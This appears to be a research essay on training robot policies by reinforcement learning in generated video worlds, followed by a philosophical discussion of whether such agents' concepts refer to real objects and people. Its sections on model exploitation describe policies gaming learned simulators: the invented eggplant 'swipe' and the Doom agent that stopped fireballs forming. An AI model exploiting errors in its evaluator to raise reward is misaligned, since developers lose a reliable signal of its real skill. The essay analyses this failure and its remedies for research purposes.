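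The second column of results shows that generated footage alone was not enough to improve the policy much. For this version, the researchers let the starting policy act in the same generated world for the same number of steps, kept the rollouts that a judge model accepted, and trained the policy to imitate them together with the original demonstrations. They suggest that imitation is more vulnerable than reinforcement learning to errors in the generated video and to failures that the judge accepts. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts and collects new rollouts as the policy changes.

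### How fair was the simulator comparison?

SIMPLER is a hand-built simulator that reproduces the WidowX and several of its tasks. The researchers added digital copies of the test scenes to it, so the policy trained in SIMPLER had already practised the four test tasks, but it still did worse on three of them.

On the fourth task, closing the drawer, practice in SIMPLER did better, while practice in the generated world brought no gain over imitation. This was also the only task that the starting policy often completed in SIMPLER. On the others, a reward of 0 or 1 would have given nearly every attempt a 0, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. In SIMPLER, the researchers therefore gave the policy 0.1 at each step for each of five conditions it met, such as grasping or lifting the object, and 1 for success. The program then added up the rewards from all the steps.

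This reward may have hurt the SIMPLER policy's performance. If all five conditions can hold at once, as their descriptions suggest, the policy gets as much reward for holding an eggplant in the air for two steps as for putting it in the sink. Its worse results with the eggplant could come from the simulator's images, its physics or this reward, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

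The four tasks also come from only two scenes, and the two tasks in each scene undo each other. Some results may come from fewer than 50 attempts. A success rate of 17 ± 17% can't come from five groups of ten attempts, but it would fit three groups of ten with five successes in one group and none in the others. An appendix lists only three real tasks and leaves out the yellow basket.

### Practising on the scene at hand

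A world model needs only one picture to start a rollout, so a robot can photograph an unfamiliar scene and practise in a generated version of it before moving. *World-Gymnast* tried this with images from the test scenes. Success at closing a real drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but the policy generally got worse at the other tasks. A household robot with this problem would need a separate copy of its policy for each job, or a way to practise many tasks together.

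They also corrected the world model with real attempts, recording about 100 rollouts for each of the four tasks and training WorldGym further on them. After practising in the updated world, the policy closed the real drawer 95% of the time, up from 62%. They give no figures for the other three tasks, so it is unclear whether the update helped with the eggplant.

Three further versions practised with extra objects in the scene, new instructions or additional tasks. They succeeded 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 74% for the main version. But a judge model scored these attempts in WorldGym, so the results can't show whether the changes help a real robot.

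### Bricks, bread and a campus

Other teams have tested similar methods on harder tasks. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot on sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packing clothes into a backpack and closing a box. After practice in a generated world, the robot succeeded 85%, 85% and 95% of the time. The method with the next-best average learned only from recorded attempts and succeeded 50%, 40% and 60% of the time.

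Yang and colleagues do not say how many attempts these percentages represent. They also report 70% for brick sorting in the experiments where they removed parts of the system, but 85% for the complete system in the main comparison. The gap shows how much such numbers can vary between test runs, but even the lower figure is well above 50%.

*World4RL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single robot arm on six tasks, including picking up an apple, pressing a button and taking out a piece of bread. For each task, the team recorded 50 human demonstrations, 50 attempts by an early policy and 50 sequences of random movements. The policy then practised in the resulting generated world, without further real attempts. It succeeded in 112 of 120 real trials, or 93%. The paper reports an improvement of 25 percentage points over the starting policy's average of 68.3%. However, the starting policy's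 results for the individual tasks average 60%, which would make the improvement 33 points.

The practised policy looks less impressive beside a stronger imitation method. Diffusion Policy, which generates movements from noise much as a video model generates frames, reached 88% by copying demonstrations and was better than the practised policy at putting bread in. Every trial of a task began with the same arrangement of objects and the same robot pose, so the trials provide little evidence of how the practised policy would handle an apple in a new place.

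In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), people demonstrate tasks in the generated world, and the policy learns to imitate these generated demonstrations. For example, a person moves a control device as though picking up a mug, and the world model generates video of a robot arm picking one up, though there is no real mug on the table. For each task, the world model learned from about 600 recordings of the real robot, which took one person about six hours to collect.

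Wang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, either real or generated. Diffusion Policy scored 90.3% with real demonstrations and 87.9% with generated ones. ACT scored slightly higher with generated demonstrations (76.2%) than with real ones (73.6%). But π0.5, a large policy that had already learned from many robots, scored 88.8% with real demonstrations and 73.1% with generated ones. Each real-world result comes from ten trials, and the averages appear to include one task in a hand-built simulator.

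These results show how useful a generated world can be when a person chooses the movements. A person trying to pick up a mug has no reason to search for movements that the model predicts wrongly. Reinforcement learning can favor those movements, because an error that looks like success earns reward.

A robot can also practise without any generated pictures. Wang, Gao and Shen (2026), in *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models*, trained a model to score how close a series of movements would bring a wheeled robot to the place shown in a goal photograph. They then used these scores to train the robot's navigation policy. In six real settings, the robot got within half a metre of the goal 66.7% of the time with this policy, compared with 33.3% for each of two imitation methods. The paper does not report how many attempts were made in each setting.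 If there was only one, the policy succeeded four times and each imitation method twice.

They also tested whether a model that does generate pictures could pick the right movements. Given a starting view, a goal view and three possible movement sequences from their own recordings, it picked the correct sequence 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their own model picked correctly 91% of the time when it received the goal at the start. Realistic frames of a campus path may therefore be a poor guide to how far the robot has travelled along it.

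### From recorded driving to real roads

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), researchers at the driver-assistance company comma.ai trained driving policies on recorded human driving in two kinds of simulation, and reported deploying the policies in the company's system in real cars on public roads. One kind warps recorded frames to show roughly what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position, and the other uses a learned world model.

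Warping leaves visible distortions, which tend to grow as the simulated car moves away from the human driver's path. The comma.ai researchers discuss the risk that a policy will use these artefacts as a shortcut. It can infer from the amount of distortion how far it has drifted, and steer back without using the lane as a guide. A real road has no such distortion, so the policy loses its cue. A learned world model doesn't warp the recording, but it may produce artefacts of its own, which are harder to list in advance.

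The deployment shows that a policy can learn usable driving this way. It is a weaker test than driving unsupervised, since a person in the car can take over. Ordinary traffic also rarely includes the half-second before a crash, where the two driving world models discussed above made their worst errors.

### How a policy exploits its world

The comma.ai shortcut is a case of model exploitation, which the notation introduced at the start makes easy to state. If ρ(π) is the reward that policy π would earn in reality and ρ̂(π) is what it earns in the generated world, then

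ρ̂(π) = ρ(π) + [ρ̂(π) − ρ(π)]

Training raises the left-hand side. It can do so by improving the policy's real skill (the first term on the right) or by increasing the reward that exists only in the generated world (the term in brackets). The training program never measures ρ, so training alone doesn't show which of the two has gone up.

Here is how this could happen with the eggplant, using invented numbers. Suppose a careful grasp gets the eggplant into the sink 60% of the time in both the real kitchen and the generated one. A quick swipe works 5% of the time in the real kitchen but 80% of the time in the generated one, because the world model has learned from few near misses and often generates an eggplant stuck to the gripper. Reinforcement learning will favour the swipe. The developers will see success rise from 60% to 80% in the generated kitchen, while success in the real kitchen would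 fall to 5%.

World models can show an action succeeding when it should fail. Jiang and colleagues took the movements from a failed attempt to pull a coffee cup in a hand-built simulator and fed them to four world models. Their own model reproduced the failure, but the other three generated a successful pull.

The best-known early example comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). Their agent learned to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom by practising entirely inside a learned model of the game. In some versions of the model, the agent found ways to move that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs fade away as they began to form.

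Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the model's predictions were. With very little randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the actual game, slightly worse than an agent moving at random. With more randomness, it survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. The noisier world was harder, and tricks that relied on a specific error in the model no longer worked reliably. Too much randomness made the model too hard to learn from, and the agent did worse.

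### Why long rollouts are risky

Even a policy that isn't looking for errors will meet more of them in a longer rollout. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of a material error, meaning one that could change whether the attempt succeeds. If the errors are independent, the chance that a rollout of n steps has none is

(1 − 0.01)^n

A 40-step rollout, the length used in *World-Gymnast*, has about a 67% chance of containing no material error, so about one rollout in three contains one. The chance of no material error is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100.

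Real errors accumulate from frame to frame, so they are not independent. The policy also affects the error rate. If a certain swipe triggers a favourable error, training makes that swipe more common, so an error rate that starts at 1% may be much higher by the end of training.

The *Interactive World Simulator* can run for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second, or about 9,000 steps. The chance of a material error at each step would have to be about 1 in 22,000 for 67% of such runs to contain none. The researchers claim that the interaction stays stable for that long, which is a lower standard than being free of material errors.

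### Limiting exploitation

Shorter rollouts are the simplest remedy. In *RISE*, the policy starts from a recorded moment and proposes a short series of movements, and the world model generates frames of the result. The policy may continue from those frames once before the program returns to a recorded moment. A separate network, the value model, estimates from the frames how much closer the robot has come to finishing, so the world model never has to generate the whole task.

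This moves some of the risk from the world model to the value model. When Yang and colleagues trained the value model only to estimate how far along a task was, it was not sensitive enough to small failures. They added training on successful and failed attempts, and without it performance on brick sorting fell from 70% to 35%. A version that practised new movements but never continued from generated frames reached only 40%, so giving up generated frames does not solve the problem either.

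A penalty for uncertainty discourages the policy from going where the world model is unreliable. In a common form, used in *MOPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2020), the program replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̃ = r̂ − λu

Here u estimates how uncertain the model is about the result of an action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Developers can estimate u by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. If half of the models generate an eggplant in the gripper and half generate one on the counter, the penalty lowers the reward for the swipe, so the agent has less reason to choose it.

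This method can fail when models trained on the same footage share an error. In the driving example above, every model that fitted the recordings would generate a child whenever the agent braked, so their predictions would agree and the penalty would be small. Yang and colleagues list practice that accounts for uncertainty as future work, so their results don't depend on it.

Another remedy is to keep the policy close to behaviour that the recordings cover. Dreamer 4 and the navigation robot both use a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Jiang and colleagues instead limit how much the policy can vary its movements while practising, capping their standard deviation at 1, where a common setting allows about 7.4. On two simulated tasks, removing the cap made the results worse and more erratic. *World-Gymnast*, by contrast, drops the usual penalty and makes the policy's choices more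 varied to encourage exploration. It relies on a limit on the size of each update to keep training stable.

*RISE* keeps the policy close to recorded behavior by mixing recorded data into every round of training. The best mixture, with 60% recorded data, gave 50% success at brick sorting. Success fell to 5% with 10% recorded data and to 30% with 90%. Yang and colleagues think that with too little recorded data the policy forgets what it learned, and that with too much it can't learn anything beyond the recordings. Staying close to demonstrations makes a policy less vulnerable to the world model's errors, but also less likely to discover a better way to hold a brick.

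All these methods leave the world model's errors in place. New real data can correct those errors, especially if it records what happens when the current policy acts, as the rollouts that improved drawer closing in *World-Gymnast* did. If the policy has learned to swipe at eggplants, a few real attempts will show the eggplant staying on the counter, and the updated model should stop rewarding the swipe. The policy may then learn to exploit a different error, so developers need to repeat the process.

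A world model used for practice also needs to be trained on failed attempts. Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *WAM-RL*, updated a world model with successful attempts only. Their model generates plans that a second network turns into movements, rather than a world to practice in, and they tested it only in hand-built simulators. Success rose from 68% to 82% on one set of tasks and from 19% to 22% on another. After the update, the model more often generated a robot recovering from a failed grasp. That is helpful in a plan, but a practice world that generated recoveries too readily would teach a robot that dropping things has no consequences.

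Scores from inside a generated world can't replace these real checks. Wang and colleagues ran several robot policies in their *Interactive World Simulator* and on the real robot, and policies that did better in one generally did better in the other. On three of the four tasks, scores in the generated world were slightly too high. But these policies had learned by imitating real demonstrations. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in the generated world might have learned to exploit that world's errors, which could raise its score there.

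### What a working skill reveals

A policy that gets a real eggplant into a real sink in 36 of 50 attempts must be responding to something that generated and real eggplants share. How much this shows the policy has learned about eggplants depends on what else could explain the success. In the *World4RL* trials, the objects always started in the same place, so a policy could do well by repeating nearly the same movement. Sorting bricks from a moving belt is stronger evidence, because the robot has to follow each brick, recognise its colour and choose a bin. The navigation robot can't simply have memorised a route, because it reached the same indoor goal from different starting points and its training data contained no indoor scenes.

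It is harder to say how much of this understanding came from the generated world. OpenVLA-OFT had already imitated real demonstrations, so practice in the generated world may mainly have taught it to use what it already recognised. The policies in the *Interactive World Simulator* that learned a task only from generated demonstrations are a better test. They could handle real mugs, so generated frames can carry enough information about mugs to guide a real robot. But the model that produced those frames had learned from recordings of the same robot and kind of task, and people had chosen all the movements.

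None of these trials was designed to reveal what a policy values. The robot receives an instruction, attempts the task and stops. It moves the eggplant even though no judge model rewards it during the real test, but habit would be enough to explain that. The trials also can't distinguish a goal about real eggplants from a goal about pictures of them, because nobody gave the arm a photograph of an eggplant to put in front of the camera.

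For the fallen pedestrian, a trial that counted people left standing would record propping them up as an excellent case of transfer.

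## Does real footage make an agent's concepts refer to real things?

Judy and Trudy are identical twins. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, so its appearance can't be what makes it a photograph of Judy. It seems to be a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dennis Stampe drew attention to this sort of case in 1977 and helped start a line of work that explains thought in a similar way. On a causal theory, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause the mental representations those thoughts contain.

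If something like this holds for artificial agents, an agent's concept of an eggplant might refer to real eggplants because a camera once filmed real eggplants. The origin of the footage could then affect what the agent's concepts refer to, in a way that no test of a robot's skill would reveal.

### A chain from the kitchen to the agent

Saul Kripke developed the idea for names. Somebody who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still talk about Feynman, because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him. Hilary Putnam argued similarly that a word like "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people call water. That nature turned out to be H₂O, but on his account the word referred to the same stuff before anyone knew this.

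Let E be the internal state that becomes active when an eggplant appears in the agent's frames and guides the gripper towards it. A chain of causes runs from real eggplants to E. Light from an eggplant reaches a camera, and training adjusts the world model's weights until the model predicts the recording well. Those weights help produce a purple, oblong region in a generated frame, which activates E. If there had never been any eggplants, the agent would not have E.

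A long causal chain between an agent and real things does not in itself prevent the agent's concepts from referring to them, so it is not enough to object that the agent sees only the world model's output and never the footage. Most people have only learned about enriched uranium from others. Their thoughts are still about it even though they have never been near it, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

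The comparison with testimony is limited. A pupil who learns about uranium adopts a word that her teacher already uses for uranium. Kripke's chains also depend on each speaker intending to use the name as the previous speaker did. An agent that only watches frames has no word to adopt and no such intention. An instruction like "put the eggplant in the blue sink" does give it a word, but reference through language would work just as well in a cartoon kitchen. If the footage itself makes a difference, it must do so more in the way that Judy's presence affected her photograph.

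### Looking through a photograph

In "Transparent Pictures" (1984), Kendall Walton argued that we literally see people and things through photographs of them. On his view, someone who looks at an old photograph of her great-grandmother sees her great-grandmother, much as an astronomer sees a planet through a telescope. He based this on the mechanical connection between a scene and its photograph. A painter who wrongly believes there is an eggplant on the table will paint one, while a camera records what is there whatever the photographer believes.

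Many philosophers resist this. Walton's *Looking Again through Photographs* recounts Edwin Martin's objection that footprints and seismograph traces are caused just as mechanically, yet nobody sees a foot or an earthquake through them. *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent* (Moon 2018) discusses another objection, that ordinary seeing also shows us roughly where a thing is in relation to us. A photograph of the great-grandmother doesn't show which way to walk to reach her. *Photographs Are Not Transparent* rejects Walton's thesis and reports that it has convinced few people, although many share his sense that photographs connect us to the world more firmly than other pictures do.

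Even if Walton is right about photographs, his view doesn't carry over to most generated frames. A photograph of an eggplant would have shown a bruise if the eggplant had had one, but a generated frame would look the same if one eggplant among a million training clips had been bruised. The frame is closer to the composite portraits that Francis Galton made in the nineteenth century by exposing many faces onto one plate. The process was mechanical and the faces were real, but the resulting face was not that of any actual person.

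Many rollouts, such as those in *World-Gymnast*, are an exception because they begin with a photograph. The opening frame can show a particular eggplant in a particular basket, and any bruise on it may persist in later frames. But once the gripper turns the eggplant over, the model has to generate an underside that the camera never recorded, drawing on other eggplants in other recordings. The generated object is then partly a picture of one eggplant and partly a composite of many. As the rollout continues, less of it comes from the photograph.

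### A brain in a vat, with and without a past

A thought experiment that Putnam published in 1981 seems to count against the idea that the agent's concepts refer to real things. In it, a brain has always been in a vat of nutrients, and a computer sends it the same nerve signals that it would receive if it were walking through a wood. No scientist set this up, and the universe just happens to contain the vat and the machinery that runs it. Putnam asks whether this brain is thinking about trees when it thinks "there is a tree".

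Putnam argued that a brain in a vat can't refer to trees or vats. He relied on what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls the causal constraint, the principle that a term refers to an object only if the two are causally connected in an appropriate way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains, Putnam applied this to concepts as well as words, and concluded that the brain can't even think about trees or vats. No tree ever affected the brain or the computer, so the brain's thoughts are at most about tree-like images, or about whatever in the computer produces them.

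An agent raised in a generated world also gets all its experience from a computer. To see how its situation differs, imagine two agents. The first trains in a kitchen generated by a world model that learned from real video. The second trains in a kitchen generated by an identical network, whose weights a random number generator happened to produce. Both agents receive the same frames and rewards, so they end up with the same weights and do equally well at a real sink. But eggplants played a part in producing only the first agent's E, so the second agent is in the position of Putnam's brain.

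On a causal theory, the first agent may have a concept of eggplants, while its twin can't. No experiment on the agents could tell them apart, so an engineer would have to look up how the world model was made. Some people will reject causal theories for this reason, since the difference doesn't help explain what either agent does. A defender can reply that a photograph of Judy and a photograph of Trudy may also be identical down to the last grain, even though they are photographs of different people.

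*Brains in vats, causal constraints on reference and semantic externalism* (2016) emphasises that Putnam's argument needs only a necessary condition on reference, not a complete causal theory. Footage of real eggplants therefore gives the first agent only a limited advantage. It can remove one reason for denying that E refers to eggplants, but it does not establish that E does, which depends on which causal connections are "appropriate".

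The causal constraint also doesn't distinguish real video from a cartoon. A programmer who models an eggplant for a hand-built simulator has seen eggplants, and so has an animator who draws one. A causal chain runs from real eggplants through the programmer or animator to the agent, so Jake Cannell's worry about a cartoon upbringing can't be that it lacks such a chain.

Real footage does have the advantage of depending less on what somebody believed about eggplants. An animator leaves out whatever she never noticed, such as how the stalk catches on the edge of a sink, but a camera may record it anyway. Walton's contrast between photographs and paintings is useful here even if he is wrong that we see things through photographs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that kinds of training data differ in degree, since recordings of what people perceive and do contain far more information about the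 world than text does, but text contains some too. A cartoon would presumably fall on the same scale.

### A particular eggplant or a kind of thing

Judy's photograph is of a particular person, but E doesn't need to be about a particular eggplant, since a cook who wants an eggplant will usually take any good one. Whether E refers to real eggplants therefore depends on whether the chain can link it to the kind without linking it to any individual.

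Real footage seems able to make an agent's concepts refer to real things. A plate in a field guide shows what a robin looks like without depicting any one robin, even though the artist worked from particular birds. Causal theorists disagree about what the causal relation connects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stampe connects individuals, while Jerry Fodor looks for a lawful connection between properties and Fred Dretske for a connection of information. On Stampe's version, it is hard to find an individual that E could be about unless the rollout began with a photograph. On Fodor's version, E would refer to eggplants if a law connected being an eggplant, in the right way, to the activation of E.

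It is harder to say which kind the chain connects E to, because every eggplant in the footage is also a vegetable, a purple thing and something that fits in a hand. If the laboratory that recorded the robot used a plastic eggplant, the chain leads back to plastic. By Putnam's reasoning about samples, a real eggplant at the grocer's would then be only a lookalike, as a liquid with a different chemistry would be if someone mistook it for water. People who name a kind usually have some idea of what sort of kind they mean, such as a plant or a liquid, and this helps settle what the name refers to. Nobody supplies that idea for E, and training can separate eggplants from other purple things only if the difference affects the predictions or the reward.

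The agent's concept of a person can also refer to real people, because the footage contains many of them. But people, unlike eggplants, are not interchangeable. An agent that wanted only to maximize the number of healthy pedestrians might walk past a woman with a broken wrist to help two others who had only stumbled. To care about her, it must be able to think about her in particular. On a real pavement, it could pick her out with its camera, using its general concept of a person. A generated street gives it no practice at picking out real individuals, because the figures there are not real people.

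The link is less direct for her pain. Some of the people wincing in the footage may be actors, so the agent's concept of pain may trace back both to people who were hurt and to people who were pretending.

### Eggplants or eggplant-like frames?

Fodor gave this sort of difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem. A fox seen in poor light can activate someone's concept of a dog, and we want to say that she has made a mistake. But if a concept is about whatever activates it, hers may mean "dog or fox in poor light", in which case she was right. A causal theory has to explain which causes determine what the concept is about, without assuming the answer.

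The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several kinds of unwanted cause, and each has a counterpart in a generated kitchen. A fox can make a person think of a dog because the two look alike, and rolled-up purple socks that look like an eggplant can activate E. Drugs and electrodes can make a person think of a dog when nothing dog-like is there, and a glitch in the world model can produce an eggplant from nowhere. A question about an animal named Fido can make a person think of dogs, and an instruction can activate E before any eggplant appears.

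The most important cause here is the one between the object and the thought. When someone sees a dog, the dog produces a pattern of light on her retina, and the pattern leads to the thought. Why is her thought about the dog and not the pattern? In her case, at least, a dog is normally present. In training, the agent was given an eggplant-like frame every time, with no eggplant ever in front of it.

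Stampe proposed counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, which would rule out foxes at dusk. But for an agent raised entirely in a generated kitchen, the only normal conditions are those in which a network produces its frames. The proposal therefore makes things worse, because generated frames become the normal cause of E, and a real eggplant, which the agent first sees through a physical camera, becomes the exception.

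### What information can do

Dretske tried to build content from information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he required complete reliability. Put in terms of E, the state carries the information that an eggplant is present only if

P(an eggplant is present | E is active, k) = 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows, and the probability given k alone is less than 1. In a real kitchen with good light and no purple socks, E might come close. In a generated kitchen the probability is 0, because no eggplant is ever present. To make room for later mistakes, Dretske let the period of learning decide what a concept is about. This suits a child who learns "eggplant" at a market stall, but the agent's learning period took place in the generated kitchen, where the only thing E reliably indicated was something about frames.

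Information about eggplants in general is another matter. Let X stand for facts about how eggplants look and move, V for the footage, W for the world model's weights, O for the frames that the agent receives and M for the agent's internal states after training. If each of these depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, then

I(X; M) ≤ I(X; O) ≤ I(X; W) ≤ I(X; V)

Here I(X; M) is the mutual information between X and M, which measures how much M reduces one's uncertainty about X. This result, the data-processing inequality, shows that the agent can't end up with more information about eggplants than the footage contained. It sets no lower limit, but the success of some policies with real eggplants suggests that a useful amount gets through. (A judge model trained on other pictures opens a second channel, as does starting the agent from a language model.)

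So the agent can carry a lot of information about eggplants in general but none about an eggplant in front of it. The twin agent from the lucky random network shows why general information isn't enough for reference. The twin's states match eggplants just as well, and we could learn facts about eggplants from them, but they match only by coincidence.

### What the state is for

In his later work, Dretske put more weight on function, and Ruth Millikan built her theory on it. A standard example is the frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things, including pellets that an experimenter rolls past. On Millikan's theory, the state that triggers the snap represents food, because it helped the frog's ancestors only when the small, dark thing was food. A snap at a pellet is therefore a mistake, however often it happens.

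This gives a principled way to separate dogs from foxes and from patterns on the retina, but it also implies that the agent's E does not represent real eggplants. What E represents depends on what made it useful during training. In the worked example above, the rollouts that earned a reward, including the one with the eggplant behind the tap, all had frames that the judge accepted, and no real eggplant contributed to any of them. The agent is like a frog whose ancestors lived on pellets, in which the state would represent pellets.

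The developers want a robot for real kitchens, but a purpose for the whole robot doesn't automatically give a function to each state inside it. Artefacts do seem to get functions from their makers' purposes, as a corkscrew does before anyone has opened a bottle with it. But the corkscrew's maker also shaped the spiral to grip corks, whereas training shaped E, and the developers' hopes influenced training only through the judge.

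However, if developers test versions of the agent in a real kitchen during training and keep the ones that succeed there, a version can be kept because its E responded to an actual eggplant. In the main *World-Gymnast* experiment, the real trials came after practice in the generated world had ended, so they could not have affected that practice.

An agent might need only a small share of real experience for its concepts to refer to real things. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals may often misrepresent a predator as present, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. A hare might bolt at a hundred rustles, only one of them made by a fox, and its alarm would still be about predators, since that one occasion explains why the alarm persists. Similarly, an agent could spend nearly all its time with generated eggplants and still have a concept of real ones,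 provided that its success with real ones explains why the internal state persists. Dretske's stricter condition on information would not allow this.

Fodor distrusted explanations by function and proposed a different test, asymmetric dependence. Foxes at dusk cause thoughts of dogs only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too, but if people got better at recognising foxes, dogs would still cause them. Fodor's test concerns how the causes depend on each other now, not the order in which somebody learned them. Real and generated eggplants both activate E because they produce similar images, and it seems that either could go on doing so without the other. By Fodor's test, E would then mean "eggplant or generated eggplant". An agent would come closer to the right asymmetry if it stopped treating something as an eggplant when it discovered that the frames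 were generated.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière combine information and function in an account meant for neural networks. They start from Stevan Harnad's question of how a computer's symbols could be about anything if the computer can connect them only to other symbols. Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese, with no other language to help, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters. Language models process vectors, which are lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version the vector grounding problem.

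Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that linking a word to a picture inside the same system leaves open what makes the picture about anything, even though a picture of an eggplant seems closer to an eggplant than the word does. They call this kind of link between word and picture sensorimotor grounding and distinguish it from referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents.

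Their thought experiment describes something close to a video world model. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. Millions of people have one from birth. A network trains on the recordings by predicting what comes next, until it can generate new streams of experience that nobody can distinguish from recorded ones. This network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anything could, but it would not follow that its states refer to things in the world. DreamDojo, which learned from first-person video and inferred actions, is a crude version of this network.

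In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), referential grounding requires that a system's states have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and that a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière locate this history in fine-tuning for a chatbot. When human raters reward true answers, the states that survive do so partly because they carry information about the world. Next-word prediction alone doesn't set a standard of truth about the world, because a prediction is right or wrong depending on the text.

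Whether a video world model's representations refer to real things depends on what it had to learn to predict well. In a later blog post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough for reference. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, and these states affect their output. A video world model's representations of depth and of where solid objects are may refer to real things in a similar way, because footage is hard to predict without them. Its representation of a pedestrian's pain is much less likely to refer to real pain, since acted pain can look just the same.

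The agent is one step further from the real world than the world model is, because it learns from what the model generates. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to reply in their place. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it. If the world model is the octopus, the agent is somebody who learned telegraphy only from the octopus. Practice with a judge adds a standard of success, but when the rollout is generated, the judge compares the frames with an instruction, not with the state of a real kitchen. Much of what the frames show may be accurate about real kitchens, but the agent's success is still judged by the frames.

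None of this fully applies to the systems that researchers have built. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in the same post that a model with image input needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels, and that robot policies trained on images and movements together may have one. In such a policy, some states persist because they help it choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world. OpenVLA-OFT, the policy behind *World-Gymnast*, learned from recordings of a physical arm before it acted in a generated kitchen, so real objects had already helped to shape its states. Dreamer 4's policy works directly from internal representations that its world model learned from recorded play, so the footage has in a sense shaped the policy too, although it shows Minecraft rather than the real world.

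Coelho Mollo and Millière add that what a network's states represent may not match human concepts at all. E might be about purple things that stay where the gripper leaves them, a category that includes most eggplants and a few toys. An agent with this concept would refer to real things but pursue something slightly different from what its developers intended.

The account has critics. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the blog post, points out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple feedback controllers, such as a car's cruise control, to guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for a state to be about something, then a cruise control has states about speed. One can accept this, since representing something need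 not involve understanding it, but grounding is then a modest achievement. An agent's states might represent pedestrians in this sense without bringing the agent any closer to caring about them.

### If generated eggplants are real things

Chalmers (2018) argues in *The Virtual and the Real* that virtual objects are real digital objects, not fictions, and that someone who perceives them need not be under an illusion. On this view, an agent in a generated kitchen that fails to refer to real eggplants might still refer to digital ones. It would have true beliefs about where they are and a goal that it regularly achieves, but from the developers' point of view, those beliefs and that goal would be about the wrong things.

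This fits a hand-built simulator better than a generated world. A simulator's program stores each eggplant's position and shape, and this record is a good candidate for the digital object. Chalmers emphasizes such data structures when he clarifies his view in *The Virtual as the Digital*. A video world model may have no such definite record. If the agent shuts an eggplant in a drawer and looks elsewhere for longer than the model's context lasts, the model may generate an eggplant when the drawer opens again. But it is unclear what would make this the same digital eggplant, or whether any digital eggplant existed in the meantime. Researchers have found traces of depth and layout inside such networks, but these fall some way short of a lasting object for each vegetable.

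Some virtual things also count as real things of their kind. A virtual calculator is a real calculator because it calculates. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, attributes this example to Chalmers and objects that games and virtual worlds always implement their source material selectively. A generated game of draughts may well be a real game of draughts if the moves follow the rules, but a generated eggplant can be cooked or go to seed only in pictures.

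*Virtual Realism* (Beisbart 2019) tests Chalmers's view by comparing virtual reality with scientific simulations. A meteorologist who runs a simulated storm is usually thinking about weather, not digital storms. She treats the simulation as a representation because she knows what it is and checks it against real weather. An agent could treat the eggplants in a generated kitchen the same way if it knew the kitchen was generated and used it to learn about real kitchens, but it would have no reason to if it had never known anything else.

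The difference between a digital thing and a real one matters most for the fallen pedestrian. Chalmers has long held that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not what it is made of, so a sufficiently detailed digital person would be a real person with real pain. But a video world model can generate the pedestrian without containing anything organised like the mind of someone in pain. If she is a digital object, she is a digital figure, much as a statue of a woman is a real object but not a real woman. An agent that helped her would be referring to that figure and not to a person.

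### How the theories apply to both cases

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers have not agreed on how to identify the causes that determine a concept's content, so the table compares the theories. The agent in the table starts from an untrained network, sees only generated frames and gets its reward from a judge model. The world model that generates the frames learned from real footage of eggplants and people.

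| Theory | What the agent's "eggplant" is about | What its concept of the fallen pedestrian is about | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain to the origin | Probably eggplants as a kind | Probably people as a kind; for pain, a mixture of real and acted pain | Plastic eggplants or animated people in the footage |
| Seeing through photographs | At most the eggplant in a starting photograph | At most a passer-by in a starting photograph | Recorded frames in place of generated ones |
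| Normal conditions | Eggplant-like frames | Frames of people | Training mostly through a camera in real places |
| Information during learning | Eggplant-like frames | Postures and faces in frames | Learning in which the state is active only when the real thing is present |
| Function | Frames of eggplants that the judge accepts | Figures that look well to the judge | Keeping the versions that succeed with real eggplants, or whose help leaves real people better off |
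| Asymmetric dependence | Eggplants or generated eggplants | People or generated people | Training the agent to treat generated cases as mistakes |
| Information with a history of selection | Not yet real eggplants: the information is there, the function is missing | Not yet real people, and least of all their pain | Starting from a policy that learned on real objects; rewards that depend on facts outside the frames |
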